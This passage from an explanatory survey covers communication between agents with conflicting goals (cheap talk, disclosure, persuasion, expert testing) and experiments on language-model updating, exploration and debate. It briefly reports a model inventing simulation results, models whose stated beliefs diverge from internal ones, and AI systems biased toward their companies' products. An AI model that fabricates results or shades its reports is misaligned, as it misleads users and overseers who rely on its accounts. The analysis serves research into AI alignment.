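Nayebi assumes that the agents report honestly, that they know what information each of the others could have and so can interpret one another's messages, and that the human wants to cooperate. He expects noise and strategic misreporting only to make agreement harder, so the lower bounds would still hold without these favourable assumptions.

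### Good decisions with few bits

Agents often talk to decide something, and agreement can then be a poor guide to when they should stop. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which Alice and Bob each make one of n possible observations and send messages to Charlie, who then chooses one of m actions. All three get the same reward, and they know how likely each pair of observations is. The communication complexity of a game, CC, is the smallest number of bits that would let Charlie achieve a given expected reward, however long it would take to work out the right messages.

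We can extend the two-coin example to show how badly agreement can do. Suppose Alice and Bob each see five fair coins, and Charlie gets a reward of 1 if he correctly says which of Alice's coins match Bob's, and 0 otherwise. Alice and Bob both think all 32 possible answers are equally likely, so they agree from the start and would learn nothing by exchanging probabilities. Charlie then has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. With ten bits, they could tell him what every coin shows, and he would always be right. The expected reward from agreement is therefore 1/32, or 2^(−CC/2), where CC is the ten bits of communication.

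Bedaywi and colleagues prove that this is the worst possible result if the agreement is lasting, meaning that the chosen action would never change however long the agents continued. But reaching lasting agreement can take a number of rounds proportional to n, the number of possible observations, even in games whose communication complexity, the number of bits needed for a good decision, is small and fixed. With a million possible observations, it could take on the order of a million rounds, although Alice could state her observation in 20 bits. Aaronson's bound still holds because it allows agreement to be approximate and temporary.

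They also give a better method for finding good messages, which is hard because even a single bit from Alice divides her n observations into two groups, and there are about 2ⁿ ways to do this. Their algorithm first simplifies the game by merging observations into a limited number of categories. It chooses the categories so that, for any set of Alice's observations combined with any set of Bob's, merging hardly changes their contribution to each action's expected reward. Alice and Bob then tell Charlie only which categories their observations belong to.

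If the best possible protocol achieves an expected reward of α with CC bits, this method achieves at least α − ε with 2^(O(CC))/ε² bits, where O(CC) means at most a constant multiple of CC. Its running time grows only as a power of n, m and 1/ε. The number of bits doesn't depend on n but grows exponentially with CC. Some exponential growth is unavoidable for a fast algorithm that always finds perfect protocols, unless P = NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

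The method applies to more games than the results in *Collaborative Prediction* do, because the condition on joint rules implies that a fixed number of bits is enough for any given reward. But the method requires a full description of the game in advance, whereas the agents in *Collaborative Prediction* can learn from experience.

No one gains by lying in these games, because everybody gets the same reward. Goals still affect what the agents learn from each other, since the algorithm's categories depend on the rewards. If A and B work together for a good harvest, they might tell each other about rain and leave out the colour of the rock. If they work together for ore, they might report the colour and leave out the rain. Two such teams could start with the same prior and the same observations, speak honestly, and still finish with different beliefs about the rock.

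## Communication between agents with conflicting goals

The conversations in the last two sections depended on honest reports. When A wanted the mine to itself, B could learn nothing from A's reports. That case was extreme because any gain to A from a lie was a loss to B. Agents' interests usually conflict only in part, and the listener can then learn something from the speaker's reports. How much it learns depends on what it can check and what the speaker can commit to in advance.

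### Cheap talk

Economists call messages cheap talk if sending them has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and the listener can't verify them. In an equilibrium, the speaker sends the messages that are best for it given how the listener responds, and the listener responds in the way that is best for it given what it can infer. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) points out that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages have nothing to do with what the speaker knows and the listener ignores them. If the two have exactly opposed interests, no equilibrium is better than babbling for either of them. If they have the same interests, there is also a fully honest equilibrium.

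Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between. Suppose B has surveyed a mine and knows its daily chance of ore, θ, which A thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A must decide what share, a, of its workers to send there. A's loss is (θ − a)², so A wants a to equal θ. B's loss is (θ + b − a)², so B wants a to equal θ + b. A knows b.

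If b is 0.05 and A believes exact reports, B will add 0.05 to every figure. If A then subtracts 0.05, B will add 0.10, and so on without end. Vaguer messages can stop this because B must then choose between the truth and a large exaggeration.

Suppose, then, that B says only which of several intervals contains θ. A's best response is to send the midpoint of that interval. Call the boundaries between intervals t₁, t₂ and so on, with t₀ = 0 and the last one equal to 1. If θ is exactly at a cut tₙ, B must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, or it would prefer the wrong message for some values of θ close to the cut. B's ideal share at the cut is tₙ + b, so this must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

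tₙ + b = ½ × [(tₙ₋₁ + tₙ)/2 + (tₙ + tₙ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N intervals and the first has length x, the lengths add up to Nx + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since x has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

With b = 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so B can send at most three different messages. The first interval has length 0.4/3 ≈ 0.133 and the others have lengths 0.333 and 0.533, which puts the cuts at 0.133 and 0.467. A sends 7%, 30% or 73% of its workers. A bias of 0.005 would allow ten messages, and a bias of 0.1 would allow only two. If b is 0.25 or more, B can send only one message, so B's report conveys nothing.

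Crawford and Sobel prove that, under standard assumptions, every equilibrium has this form. They also show, under further assumptions, that the listener does better in the most informative equilibrium when the two agents' preferences are more alike.

B doesn't deceive A in this equilibrium. When A hears the highest message, it correctly concludes that θ is between 0.467 and 1. But B knows the exact value, and would have told A if b had been zero. Their beliefs differ because their preferences do, and the difference lasts until A has dug enough to find out θ for itself.

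B's bias also makes B worse off. The remaining variance in A's estimate averages about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if B said nothing. B's expected loss is this variance plus b², or about 0.018. If B could commit to telling the truth, its loss would be only 0.0025.

### When more can get through

Honesty is easier when there are only a few possible values to report. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. A speaker with a bias of 3/16 would exaggerate by one step, because that brings the listener closer to what the speaker wants. With a bias below 1/8, exaggerating by one step would overshoot and leave the listener further from what the speaker wants than the truth would, so the speaker is honest.

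Longer conversations can also help. Wolitzky describes a result of Vijay Krishna and John Morgan for a bias of 0.1, where the best single message tells A whether θ is above 0.3. In their conversation, B first says whether θ is above 0.2. If it is, the two agents hold a lottery, and with probability 5/9 B also says whether θ is above 0.4. The lottery keeps B honest in the first round. If θ is just below 0.2, B would like to claim that it is higher, but if the lottery then ends the conversation, A sends 60% of its workers, which is too many even for B. The average variance falls only slightly, from 0.0308 to 0.0300, but both agents benefit. Conversations of several rounds can also convey some information for biases from 0.25 up to about 0.35, where a single message conveys none.

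The agents can hold a fair lottery even if they don't trust each other. Each names a whole number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, then they add the two numbers and keep the last two digits. If one agent chooses at random, all 100 results are equally likely whatever number the other chooses.

A speaker with a strong bias about one question may have none about another. Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh give the example of a seller who wants a customer to buy one of two goods but doesn't mind which. Each good's value to the customer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The customer would have no reason to believe praise for both goods, but the seller can credibly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky questions how robust such equilibria are, because they depend on the speaker being indifferent between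 messages. A slight private preference for selling one of the goods might decide what she says.

### Evidence that can't be faked

B might be able to prove what it knows. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't misstate them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. Sanford Grossman published a similar analysis the same year. Both concluded that the salesman reveals everything, even though he always wants the buyer to think as highly of the product as possible.

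Suppose B is selling a mine that yields one, two, three, four or five loads of ore a week, all equally likely. B has a certificate that shows the number and can either present it or stay silent. B wants A's estimate of the yield to be as high as possible, while A wants it to be accurate.

1. If B never showed the certificate, A would learn nothing from silence and would estimate three loads. B would then gain by showing a certificate for four or five.
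2. If B shows fours and fives, silence means one, two or three, so A's estimate after silence falls to two. B now gains by showing a three.
3. Silence then means one or two, and A's estimate falls to 1.5, so B shows a two.
4. Only a one is left, so A takes silence to mean one load.

A ends up knowing exactly what B knows. Economists call this process unravelling. The same reasoning helps A interpret selective reports. If A knows that B has a record of twelve days' digging and B shows A only three days, all with ore, A should assume that the other nine were barren.

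Unravelling can stop early if A isn't sure that B has any evidence, as *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* discusses. Suppose there is a one-half chance that B has no certificate. A silent B may then simply have nothing to show. If B hides ones and twos, A's estimate after silence is

(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7 ≈ 2.57,

where 0.5 is the probability that B has no certificate and 0.2 is the probability that B is hiding one. This is higher than two, so B continues to hide twos, and lower than three, so B shows threes. A's estimate after silence is right on average, but if the true number is one, B knows this and A doesn't.

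The cost of proof has a similar effect. Suppose again that a mine's daily chance of ore, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that proving θ costs B as much as a fall of 0.1 in A's estimate. If B stays silent whenever θ is below some threshold, A's estimate after silence is half that threshold. At the threshold, B is indifferent between proving θ, which yields θ − 0.1, and staying silent, which yields θ/2, so the threshold is 0.2. If proof costs 0.5 or more, B never provides it.

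*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes other reasons sellers may stay silent. They may avoid testing their products so that they have nothing to disclose. They may also hold back good news now because disclosing it would make later silence about bad news harder to explain.

Jin and colleagues removed these complications in a laboratory version of the game with the numbers one to five. Over 45 rounds, with new partners and randomly assigned roles, senders disclosed less than the theory predicts. Many receivers guessed far above the average hidden number, so senders gained by hiding low numbers. Receivers normally got no feedback after a round, which made it hard to learn from their mistakes. Their guesses improved when the experimenters told them what fraction of senders had disclosed each number. An ideal Bayesian that knew the senders' strategy wouldn't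 need this help, but the results suggest that people often lack the scepticism that unravelling depends on.

### Deciding what anyone can learn

A speaker who cannot hide or distort evidence may still be able to choose which evidence is collected. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow called this Bayesian persuasion in a 2011 paper. In their best-known example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least one half. A prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible designs the investigation before knowing whether the defendant is guilty, and must report the result truthfully.

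With no investigation, the judge would convict nobody. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. The probability of an incriminating result is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and half of the defendants it incriminates are guilty. This is just enough for the judge to convict, so the conviction rate is 60%.

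No investigation could produce a higher conviction rate. A Bayesian judge's probability of guilt, averaged over all possible results, must equal its starting value of 0.3. The judge convicts only if this probability is at least 0.5, so convictions can follow in at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases.

The judge knows how the investigation works and draws the right conclusion from its result. The prosecutor sees the same result and has no further information. After an incriminating result, both therefore give guilt a probability of one half, and after any other result, both are certain of innocence. They agree, as Aumann's theorem requires, but the prosecutor's goals still affected what either of them could learn. A prosecutor who wanted accurate verdicts would have chosen a perfect investigation, and both would then have known whether the defendant was guilty.

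The same can happen at the mine. Suppose a third agent, C, designs the only survey A will get, and A will dig only if the probability of a rich mine is at least 2/3. From A's prior of one half, C can get A to dig with probability 0.5/(2/3) = 0.75. To do this, the survey has to give a good result whenever the mine is rich and half the time when it is poor. If C wanted A to stay on the farm, it would do best with no survey. In both cases A and C would assign the same probability to a rich mine, but that probability would depend on what C wanted.

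Persuasion requires commitment. If the prosecutor could run a perfect investigation in private and then announce any result, they would report that every defendant was guilty. The judge would learn nothing and would never convict. Wolitzky notes that assuming commitment is often inappropriate. For example, the assumption fits a speaker who must publish a study's design in advance better than one who can quietly rewrite the results.

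### Why a bet can't rest on opposed interests

In a bet, one side wins what the other loses, so their interests are directly opposed. Even so, an agent that offers a bet reveals information, which can make the disagreement less likely to last.

Suppose A and B have each dug for one day and kept the result private. A found ore and puts the probability that the mine is rich at 0.8. B found none and puts it at 0.2. A proposes a bet in which B pays 1 if the mine is rich and A pays 1 if it is poor. Each expects to gain 0.6 if it considers only the result of its own digging.

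But B can work out that A would propose this bet only after finding ore. One day of ore and one barren day bring B's probability back to 0.5, where the bet is worth nothing. A can also work out that B would consider accepting only after a barren day. With even a tiny fee, neither will bet.

Lehrer and Samet describe the general process, which they credit to James Sebenius and John Geanakoplos. Each time the two parties say they are willing to bet, they learn something, as in the conversation with nine states. Their probabilities end up equal, and one of them refuses to bet.

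Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's 1982 no-trade theorem covers trade more generally. For a bet, the proof averages over the cells of each bettor's information partition, as Aumann's proof does. If it is common knowledge that both bettors expect to gain, both must have a positive average gain over the same set of states under the common prior. This is impossible because their gains add up to zero in every state.

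The theorem has three main premises. The traders have a common prior, it is common knowledge that all of them accept the trade, and they had no reason to trade before they received their private information. The third can easily fail when people have different goals. A farmer may buy drought insurance from a company that agrees with her about the chance of drought, because a bad harvest would hurt her more than it would hurt the company. This trade rests on different preferences and requires no difference in beliefs. Opposed interests alone can't sustain a bet between agents who share a prior, but if their priors differ, betting can go on indefinitely, as it does in Miller and Sanchirico's proof.

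### Testing an expert who may be bluffing

A listener who can't check a report immediately may be able to test the speaker's forecasts against later data. *Merging and testing opinions* considers a tester, Alice, and a self-proclaimed expert, Bob. Alice first specifies which finite runs of data would lead her to reject each forecast Bob could announce. Bob then announces probabilities for an endless sequence of observations. A fair test gives an honest expert a high probability of passing, according to the expert's own forecast. But Bob may know nothing and choose his forecast at random just to pass.

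If Bob is honest, Alice can easily test his opinion by picking an event that is very unlikely under it and rejecting the opinion if the event happens. If Bob is strategic, whether she can test his opinion depends on which opinions she allows.

Savage's conditions require probabilities to add up over finitely many exclusive events but not over infinitely many. They therefore permit strange opinions, such as being certain that there will eventually be a barren day while giving probability zero to the first one falling on any particular date. If Alice allows every opinion that meets Savage's conditions, Bob can beat any fair test by choosing what to announce at random, in a way that makes him about as likely to pass as an honest expert, whatever data arrive.

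The proof treats the test as a game against an opponent who picks the true probabilities. If Bob knew the opponent's choice, he could announce it and would probably pass. A minimax theorem shows that Bob can do almost as well without knowing the choice, if he randomises in the right way.

Alice can solve the problem by accepting only opinions with the Blackwell–Dubins property, meaning opinions that merge with every other opinion that is absolutely continuous with respect to them. Countably additive probabilities always have this property. Some probabilities that are only finitely additive don't, because two of them can agree about every finite run of data but disagree about the infinite future, so no data will ever favour one over the other. Alice can therefore test strategic experts in a framework where data would make the compatible opinions of honest Bayesians merge, but not when she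 allows any opinion.

One test that works uses a single sequence, such as ore every day. Alice rejects an opinion once ore has turned up every day for so long that the opinion gave such a run a probability below, say, 0.05. She would reject "the mine is poor" after two days of ore and "the mine is rich" after fourteen. If Bob tosses a coin to decide which to announce, fourteen days of ore will discredit him whichever he picks. If he randomises among any finite number of opinions, a long enough run of ore would lead Alice to reject them all.

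Alice can catch a bluffing Bob with this test, but he would usually pass, because even at a rich mine the chance of ore on all of the first fourteen days is only about 4%. The paper also finds that it is hard, in general, to design a fair test that a strategic expert would fail on all but a small set of sequences.

### Making honesty pay

Alice could also pay Bob for accuracy. A proper scoring rule is a payment under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting exactly what it believes. For a report r about tomorrow's ore, one such payment is 1 − (y − r)², where y is 1 if there is ore and 0 if there isn't. If Bob's true probability is p, he expects to earn

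1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on his report, and it is smallest when r = p.

Under this rule, an exaggeration of 0.1 costs Bob only 0.01. If he also gains 0.1 for each unit by which Alice's estimate rises, he will exaggerate by 0.05. Each further increase in the exaggeration costs him more than the last, so it doesn't escalate endlessly as it would in cheap talk. If Alice knows his incentive, she can subtract 0.05 and recover p, except when p is so near 1 that he has no room to exaggerate by the full 0.05. Making the payment ten times as large would shrink the exaggeration to 0.005.

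The rule assumes that Bob cares about his expected payment and not about risk, and that somebody eventually observes the outcome. The second assumption can fail when the listener acts on the report. If B tells A that the mine is barren and A stays on the farm, A never learns whether the mine had ore and can't score the report. To score such reports, A would have to dig now and then regardless of what B said, but B's report was supposed to save A that exploration.

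Repeated dealing can replace the payment. Suppose a lie would gain B 1 today, while A's trust is worth 0.1 a day to B from tomorrow. If A discovers the lie at once and never trusts B again, B loses 0.1 × δ/(1 − δ), where δ is B's discount factor. The loss exceeds the gain only if δ is above about 0.91. So B must be patient, and A must be able to detect lies. The relationship also can't have a last day that both know in advance. B would have no reason to be honest on that day, so A wouldn't trust it then. B would therefore have nothing to lose by lying the day before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day.

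If A can check B's records, A can learn from B without payments or patience. A can ignore B's goals when A reads a complete record, provided that B had no hidden information. B may hand over the records voluntarily because of unravelling. Unravelling requires that B cannot forge the records and can share them at little cost, and that A knows how many records there are and which way B would like to mislead it.

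### Several informants

Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which a listener compares two informants' reports, believes them if they agree, and otherwise does something both informants dislike. Neither informant then gains by lying alone. But the arrangement is fragile, because an honest mistake by either one would also trigger the punishment.

Marco Battaglini found a more robust method for decisions with several dimensions. Suppose A must choose how deep and how wide to dig a mine. One informant wants a deeper mine than A does and the other wants a wider one, but they otherwise share A's aims. A can ask the first about width and the second about depth, and neither then has a reason to lie. This requires the informants' biases to point in different directions. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed that the method can also fail when there are limits on what is possible, because one report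 then restricts the effect the other can have.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which competition among AI systems protects a user whose goals none of them shares. In its example, a doctor consults several AI systems, each of which favours its own company's drugs. If every drug comes from a company that has a system, these preferences cancel out, and the average of the systems' utilities matches the doctor's. The general condition is that some weighted average of the systems' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and outcome.

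In the survey of the mine, for example, suppose two informants know whether the mine is rich. Both value A's rewards, but the first also gets a bonus of 1 if A digs, and the second if A farms. The average of their utilities is A's utility plus one half.

If the first informant commits to the misleading survey and the second says nothing, A digs 75% of the time and averages 0.6, no more than by always farming. The first informant expects 0.6 + 0.75 = 1.35 and the second expects 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. If the second informant told A the truth instead, A would dig half the time and average 0.7. The second informant would then expect 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so it has a reason to tell the truth.

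Collina and colleagues prove the general case by considering what would happen if an informant switched to the way of talking that is best for the user. In an equilibrium, no informant would gain from this switch, so any weighted average of the informants' utilities is at least as high in the equilibrium as after the switch. One such average matches the user's utility, so the user also does at least as well, or at most 2ε worse if the match is inexact.

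This proof assumes that the informants have the same information, that they don't collude, and that each commits to a way of talking before the user decides how to question them. It also assumes that a switch to honesty has the same effect whichever informant makes it, which is true if an honest informant could tell the user enough to find the best action. A second version doesn't need this last assumption, because the user tries out all the informants and then relies on only one.

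A third version covers a user who reports her beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, picks the action that looks best. It assumes that each side's information becomes less useful once the other's is known. The two coins don't meet this condition, because each was useless without the other. The guarantee is very weak for realistic conversations. With two possible actions and a 10% chance that the conversation fails to reach agreement, it takes about 60 trillion rounds to bring one of the error terms down to 0.1.

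Competition doesn't help if every informant has the same bias. If both informants at the mine got their bonus when A dug, each would prefer the misleading survey to the truth, because the survey would be worth 1.35 to them and the truth 1.2. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) studies a single misaligned system with no competitors.

Whether real AI systems differ in the right ways is an empirical question. Collina and colleagues had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's. They made 100 imperfect copies by rewording the model's instructions. The best weighted combination of the copies had about half the squared error of the best single copy. In a similar test with people's film ratings, the reduction was about 70%, although a simple average of the copies did worse than the best single copy. However, rewording instructions creates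 fairly random errors, whereas companies that all profit from the same thing would give their systems a common bias that no weighting could remove.

The guarantee also concerns how well the user does, not what she believes. An informant only has to tell her enough to choose the right action, so two users with the same informants may still disagree about anything that doesn't affect either user's choices.

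## Experiments on how AI agents update, explore and deliberate

The theorems describe agents that condition correctly on everything they observe. Because language models are now commonly used as agents, researchers have begun to measure how closely the models match this description.

### How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

Imagining data can't change a Bayesian agent's forecasts on average. Suppose an agent with a uniform prior over a coin's bias has seen 15 heads in 50 tosses, so its probability of heads on the next toss is 16/52, or about 0.31. It then invents the next 99 tosses, drawing each from its own forecasts. Its forecast for the 100th toss will vary between runs, but the average over many runs must still be 0.31. This is the martingale property from the proof of Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, applied to the agent's own forecasts.

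Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for this property. They showed the models 50 results from a simulated coin and had them continue the sequence. In continuations of 25 results, most of the models, including Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3, stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 often did not. In continuations of 100, more of them fell outside that range. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution instead of coin tosses, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, even on a short continuation.

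A later study, *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that the drift can be temporary. Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. The model's average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. When the prompt already contained five answers from separate runs, most of the early drift disappeared. A steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't guarantee it, so the model may still have departed from Bayes' rule in other ways.

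These tests involve no new evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measured how models change their beliefs when they receive some. In one example, a model reads that a speaker prefers "social observers", which should change the odds it gives to the speaker's favourite author being Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. The model's own probabilities for the evidence, given each author, imply how large the change should be. Across 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between actual and implied changes was 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model about a hundred times larger.

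The changes were also too small. Even in that Qwen model, the logarithm of the odds moved only about 0.48 times as far as it should have. Evidence as strong as a day of ore at the mine, which should multiply the odds by 4, would only roughly double them. If an agent always under-reacted by this factor, it would need about twice as much data to reach a given level of confidence, but its opinions would still merge with those of other agents. Drift is more serious, because an agent that changes its mind without evidence could end up with beliefs the data don't support.

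Imran and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. Newer models do much better if they can work through a problem before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) introduces ProteinWorld, a test in which a model must work out which of eight invented classes a protein belongs to. The model gets a prior and the exact probabilities that govern each of six experiments, then chooses experiments and gives its posterior after each result. When models had to answer immediately, the average probability they gave to the true class ended up more than 0.3 below that of an ideal Bayesian choosing its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, three models came close to the exact posteriors, and one of them, Gemma-4-31B, matched the ideal Bayesian's performance throughout.

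In a harder version, the posterior has no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported made-up simulation results. Once it could run Python code, it also matched the ideal Bayesian.

ProteinWorld gives the models a prior, but real questions rarely come with one. Filbry and colleagues also asked models about future events, such as whether a film would get a rating of 95% or higher. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers usually broke the rules of probability, so a bettor could have guaranteed a profit against the model. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the answers broke these rules in 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one case out of 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Two conversations with the same model may therefore not share a prior in Aumann's sense.

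*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can approximately follow Bayes' rule when they update, but do so less closely as an interaction goes on. It also reports that in early rounds, their internal beliefs follow the rule much more closely than the beliefs they state. An agent that hears only the stated beliefs could therefore be misled, even if the model has nothing to gain from misleading it.

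### Whether they explore enough

A gave up on the mine because further digging wasn't worth the cost, but an agent may also fail to explore because it plans badly. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gave language models multi-armed bandits, with the rules and the history of choices and payoffs in the prompt. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only with one prompt, which hinted that it should explore, listed each option's average payoff so far, and asked it to reason step by step.

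Models have improved considerably since then. Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal Bayesian in ProteinWorld, which it could not have done by choosing uninformative experiments. But its only task was to identify the protein, and it gave up no reward by experimenting, whereas it would in a bandit. ProteinWorld is therefore good evidence that a model can find out what we ask it to, but much weaker evidence that a model whose only goal is a good harvest would check the river for gold.

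It can also be hard to tell whether a model has explored too little. With a discount factor of 0.8, A was right to abandon the mine after one barren day. A model that drops an option after one bad result might be making the same calculation, so we have to compare its choices with the best policy for an agent with the same discount factor.

### Personas and motives

Exploration affects which data an agent sees, but a model's goals might also change how it weighs data it already has. Many experiments have varied a model's persona, the character a prompt tells it to adopt. An early one, *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), found that scores on reasoning tests were 33% lower on average with a physically disabled persona than with an able-bodied one. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) had a model adopt 1,500 personas to judge the same material and compared the results with human judgements. On one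 task, agreement with the humans, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.416 for the worst persona and 0.792 for the best. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because it compares the extremes of a very large group.

But a persona is different from a goal. A model that plays a character may reproduce the mistakes it associates with that character without having a goal that depends on the answer.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, came closer to testing goals. They used LLMs to repeat four studies of motivated reasoning, people's tendency to reach the conclusions they want to reach. In one of the original studies, participants who expected to have to justify their party affiliation shifted their opinions of an energy law towards their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion of the law did not.

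Pate and colleagues gave the same materials to ten models from five developers, without assigning them personas. The models' responses did not correlate strongly with those of the human participants. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the study of the energy law, and most were much lower. Several models declined to answer so often that the researchers had to leave out some comparisons.

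These models evidently didn't respond to the cues as people do, but this doesn't show that goals have no effect on them. The cues may not have given the models a motive, since a model with no party has little reason to defend one. Pate and colleagues cite earlier work in which assigning a model an occupation and a goal affected its results.

ProteinWorld would allow a cleaner test. We could give two copies of a model the same prior and the same experimental results, but promise one a reward if the protein belongs to the first class and the other a reward if it belongs to the second. Bayes' rule requires both to give the same posterior. If they didn't, we could also reward accuracy, using a proper scoring rule, to help find out whether their beliefs differed or only their reports.

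### Discussion between models

In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. *Debate or Vote* (2025) analyses this with a simple model in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Suppose an agent's count is 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer a probability of 2/3. It then hears from another agent, which is also right with probability 2/3, and adds 1 to the count for whichever answer it hears. Its new probability for the right answer is 3/4 if the other agent is right and 1/2 if not, and the average is

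2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

So the discussion doesn't bring the agent closer to the truth on average. The paper proves this for any agent whose belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to.

If three agents are each independently right with probability 2/3, a majority vote is right with probability 20/27, or about 0.74. If they instead talk until they all give the same answer, and talking doesn't change each agent's average chance of being right, that answer is right only two thirds of the time. They have lost the benefit of having three separate opinions. *Debate or Vote* attributes most of the gains from multi-agent debate to voting, and reports that experiments support its model.

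The result depends on how the agents respond to each other. If a Bayesian knew that the other agent was independently right two thirds of the time, it would double its odds on whichever answer the other gave. Its probability for the right answer would become 0.8 if the other agent was right and 0.5 if not, an average of 0.7. But copies of one model have similar training and may make the same mistakes. The more their errors overlap, the less an agent learns from another copy's agreement.

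*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes two remedies. The first is to start with more varied answers, which makes it more likely that at least one agent has the right one. The second is to give more weight to confident answers, which works if confident agents are more often right. If a right answer in the earlier example adds 1.5 to the count and a wrong one adds 0.5, the agent's average probability for the right answer rises from 0.67 to 0.71. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) instead trains models to evaluate the arguments they read, and proves that beliefs drift towards the truth if these evaluations favour the right answer strongly enough.

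Another theory, which *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) attributes to Hu and colleagues, gives conditions under which debate beats voting. It models the agents as Bayesians inferring a hidden concept behind the question, whereas *Debate or Vote* models them as counting answers. The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about what an agent learns from another's reply.

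### Different preferences on a small grid

None of these language-model experiments gave two copies of a model different goals, let them collect their own data and then compared their world models. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) comes closer, using much simpler agents on a grid of nine tiles. In active inference, an agent's preferences are represented as a probability distribution over states. The agent favours plans whose predicted states match this distribution and plans that should teach it something about its environment.

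Torresan and colleagues trained four kinds of agent, ten of each, for 200 episodes. Every agent started in the top-left corner, had the goal of reaching the bottom-right corner, and had to learn what its moves did. Six of the 256 possible sequences of four moves lead to the goal. Two kinds of agent had a preferred tile for every step along one route, while the other two had only the final goal. In each pair, one kind had hard preferences, concentrated almost entirely on one tile, and the other had soft preferences that also gave some weight to nearby tiles.

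The agents with hard intermediate goals all reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with only the final goal took longer, and their success rate dropped sharply at around episode 50. After they recovered, at least 60% of them succeeded in most episodes. But they found all six routes and learned what each move did from more tiles than the agents with intermediate goals, which kept to one route.

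A calculation shows why. For each step of a plan, an agent computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between where it expects to be and where it wants to be, and it prefers plans with a lower total. Suppose it wants to be in the bottom-right corner with probability 0.92 and in each other tile with probability 0.01. The divergence is 4.6 if it is sure it will be in a wrong tile, 0.08 if it is sure it will be in the right one, and 1.9 if it has no idea where it will be. A familiar route to the corner passes through three wrong tiles first, for a total of 13.9. A plan of the same length with completely unknown results has a total of 7.6, so the agent has a reason to try it. If the agent has an intermediate goal for every step, the total for its familiar route falls to 0.3, and it has little reason to try anything else.

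In this small example, agents with the same design and environment learned different models because they had different preferences. The example still differs considerably from the case of A and B. All the agents wanted to reach the same corner, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when agents want to end up in different places. They were also drawn to unknown plans because of the particular way their preferences were represented, and an agent that maximises expected reward might not be. Finally, 200 episodes are too few to show that the difference would last.

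Letcher and colleagues' comparison in MountainCar suggests the opposite, but neither of their agents could leave out what the other needed, whereas an agent on the grid could ignore other routes once it had found a reliable one.

### Do separately trained models come to represent the world alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging in how they represent data. As vision models and language models grow, they increasingly agree about which items are similar to each other, which is indirect evidence that models become more alike. The paper suggests that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. If this is right, what developers train a model to do may matter less as models improve.

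How much convergence researchers find between models depends on how they measure it. A local measure counts how many of each item's nearest neighbours two models have in common. A global measure compares the models' distances between items across the whole collection. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined both kinds of measure. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), large models can get high similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. After a correction based on shuffled data, global similarity grew little with model size, but local similarity still grew. Larger models agreed more about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours were.

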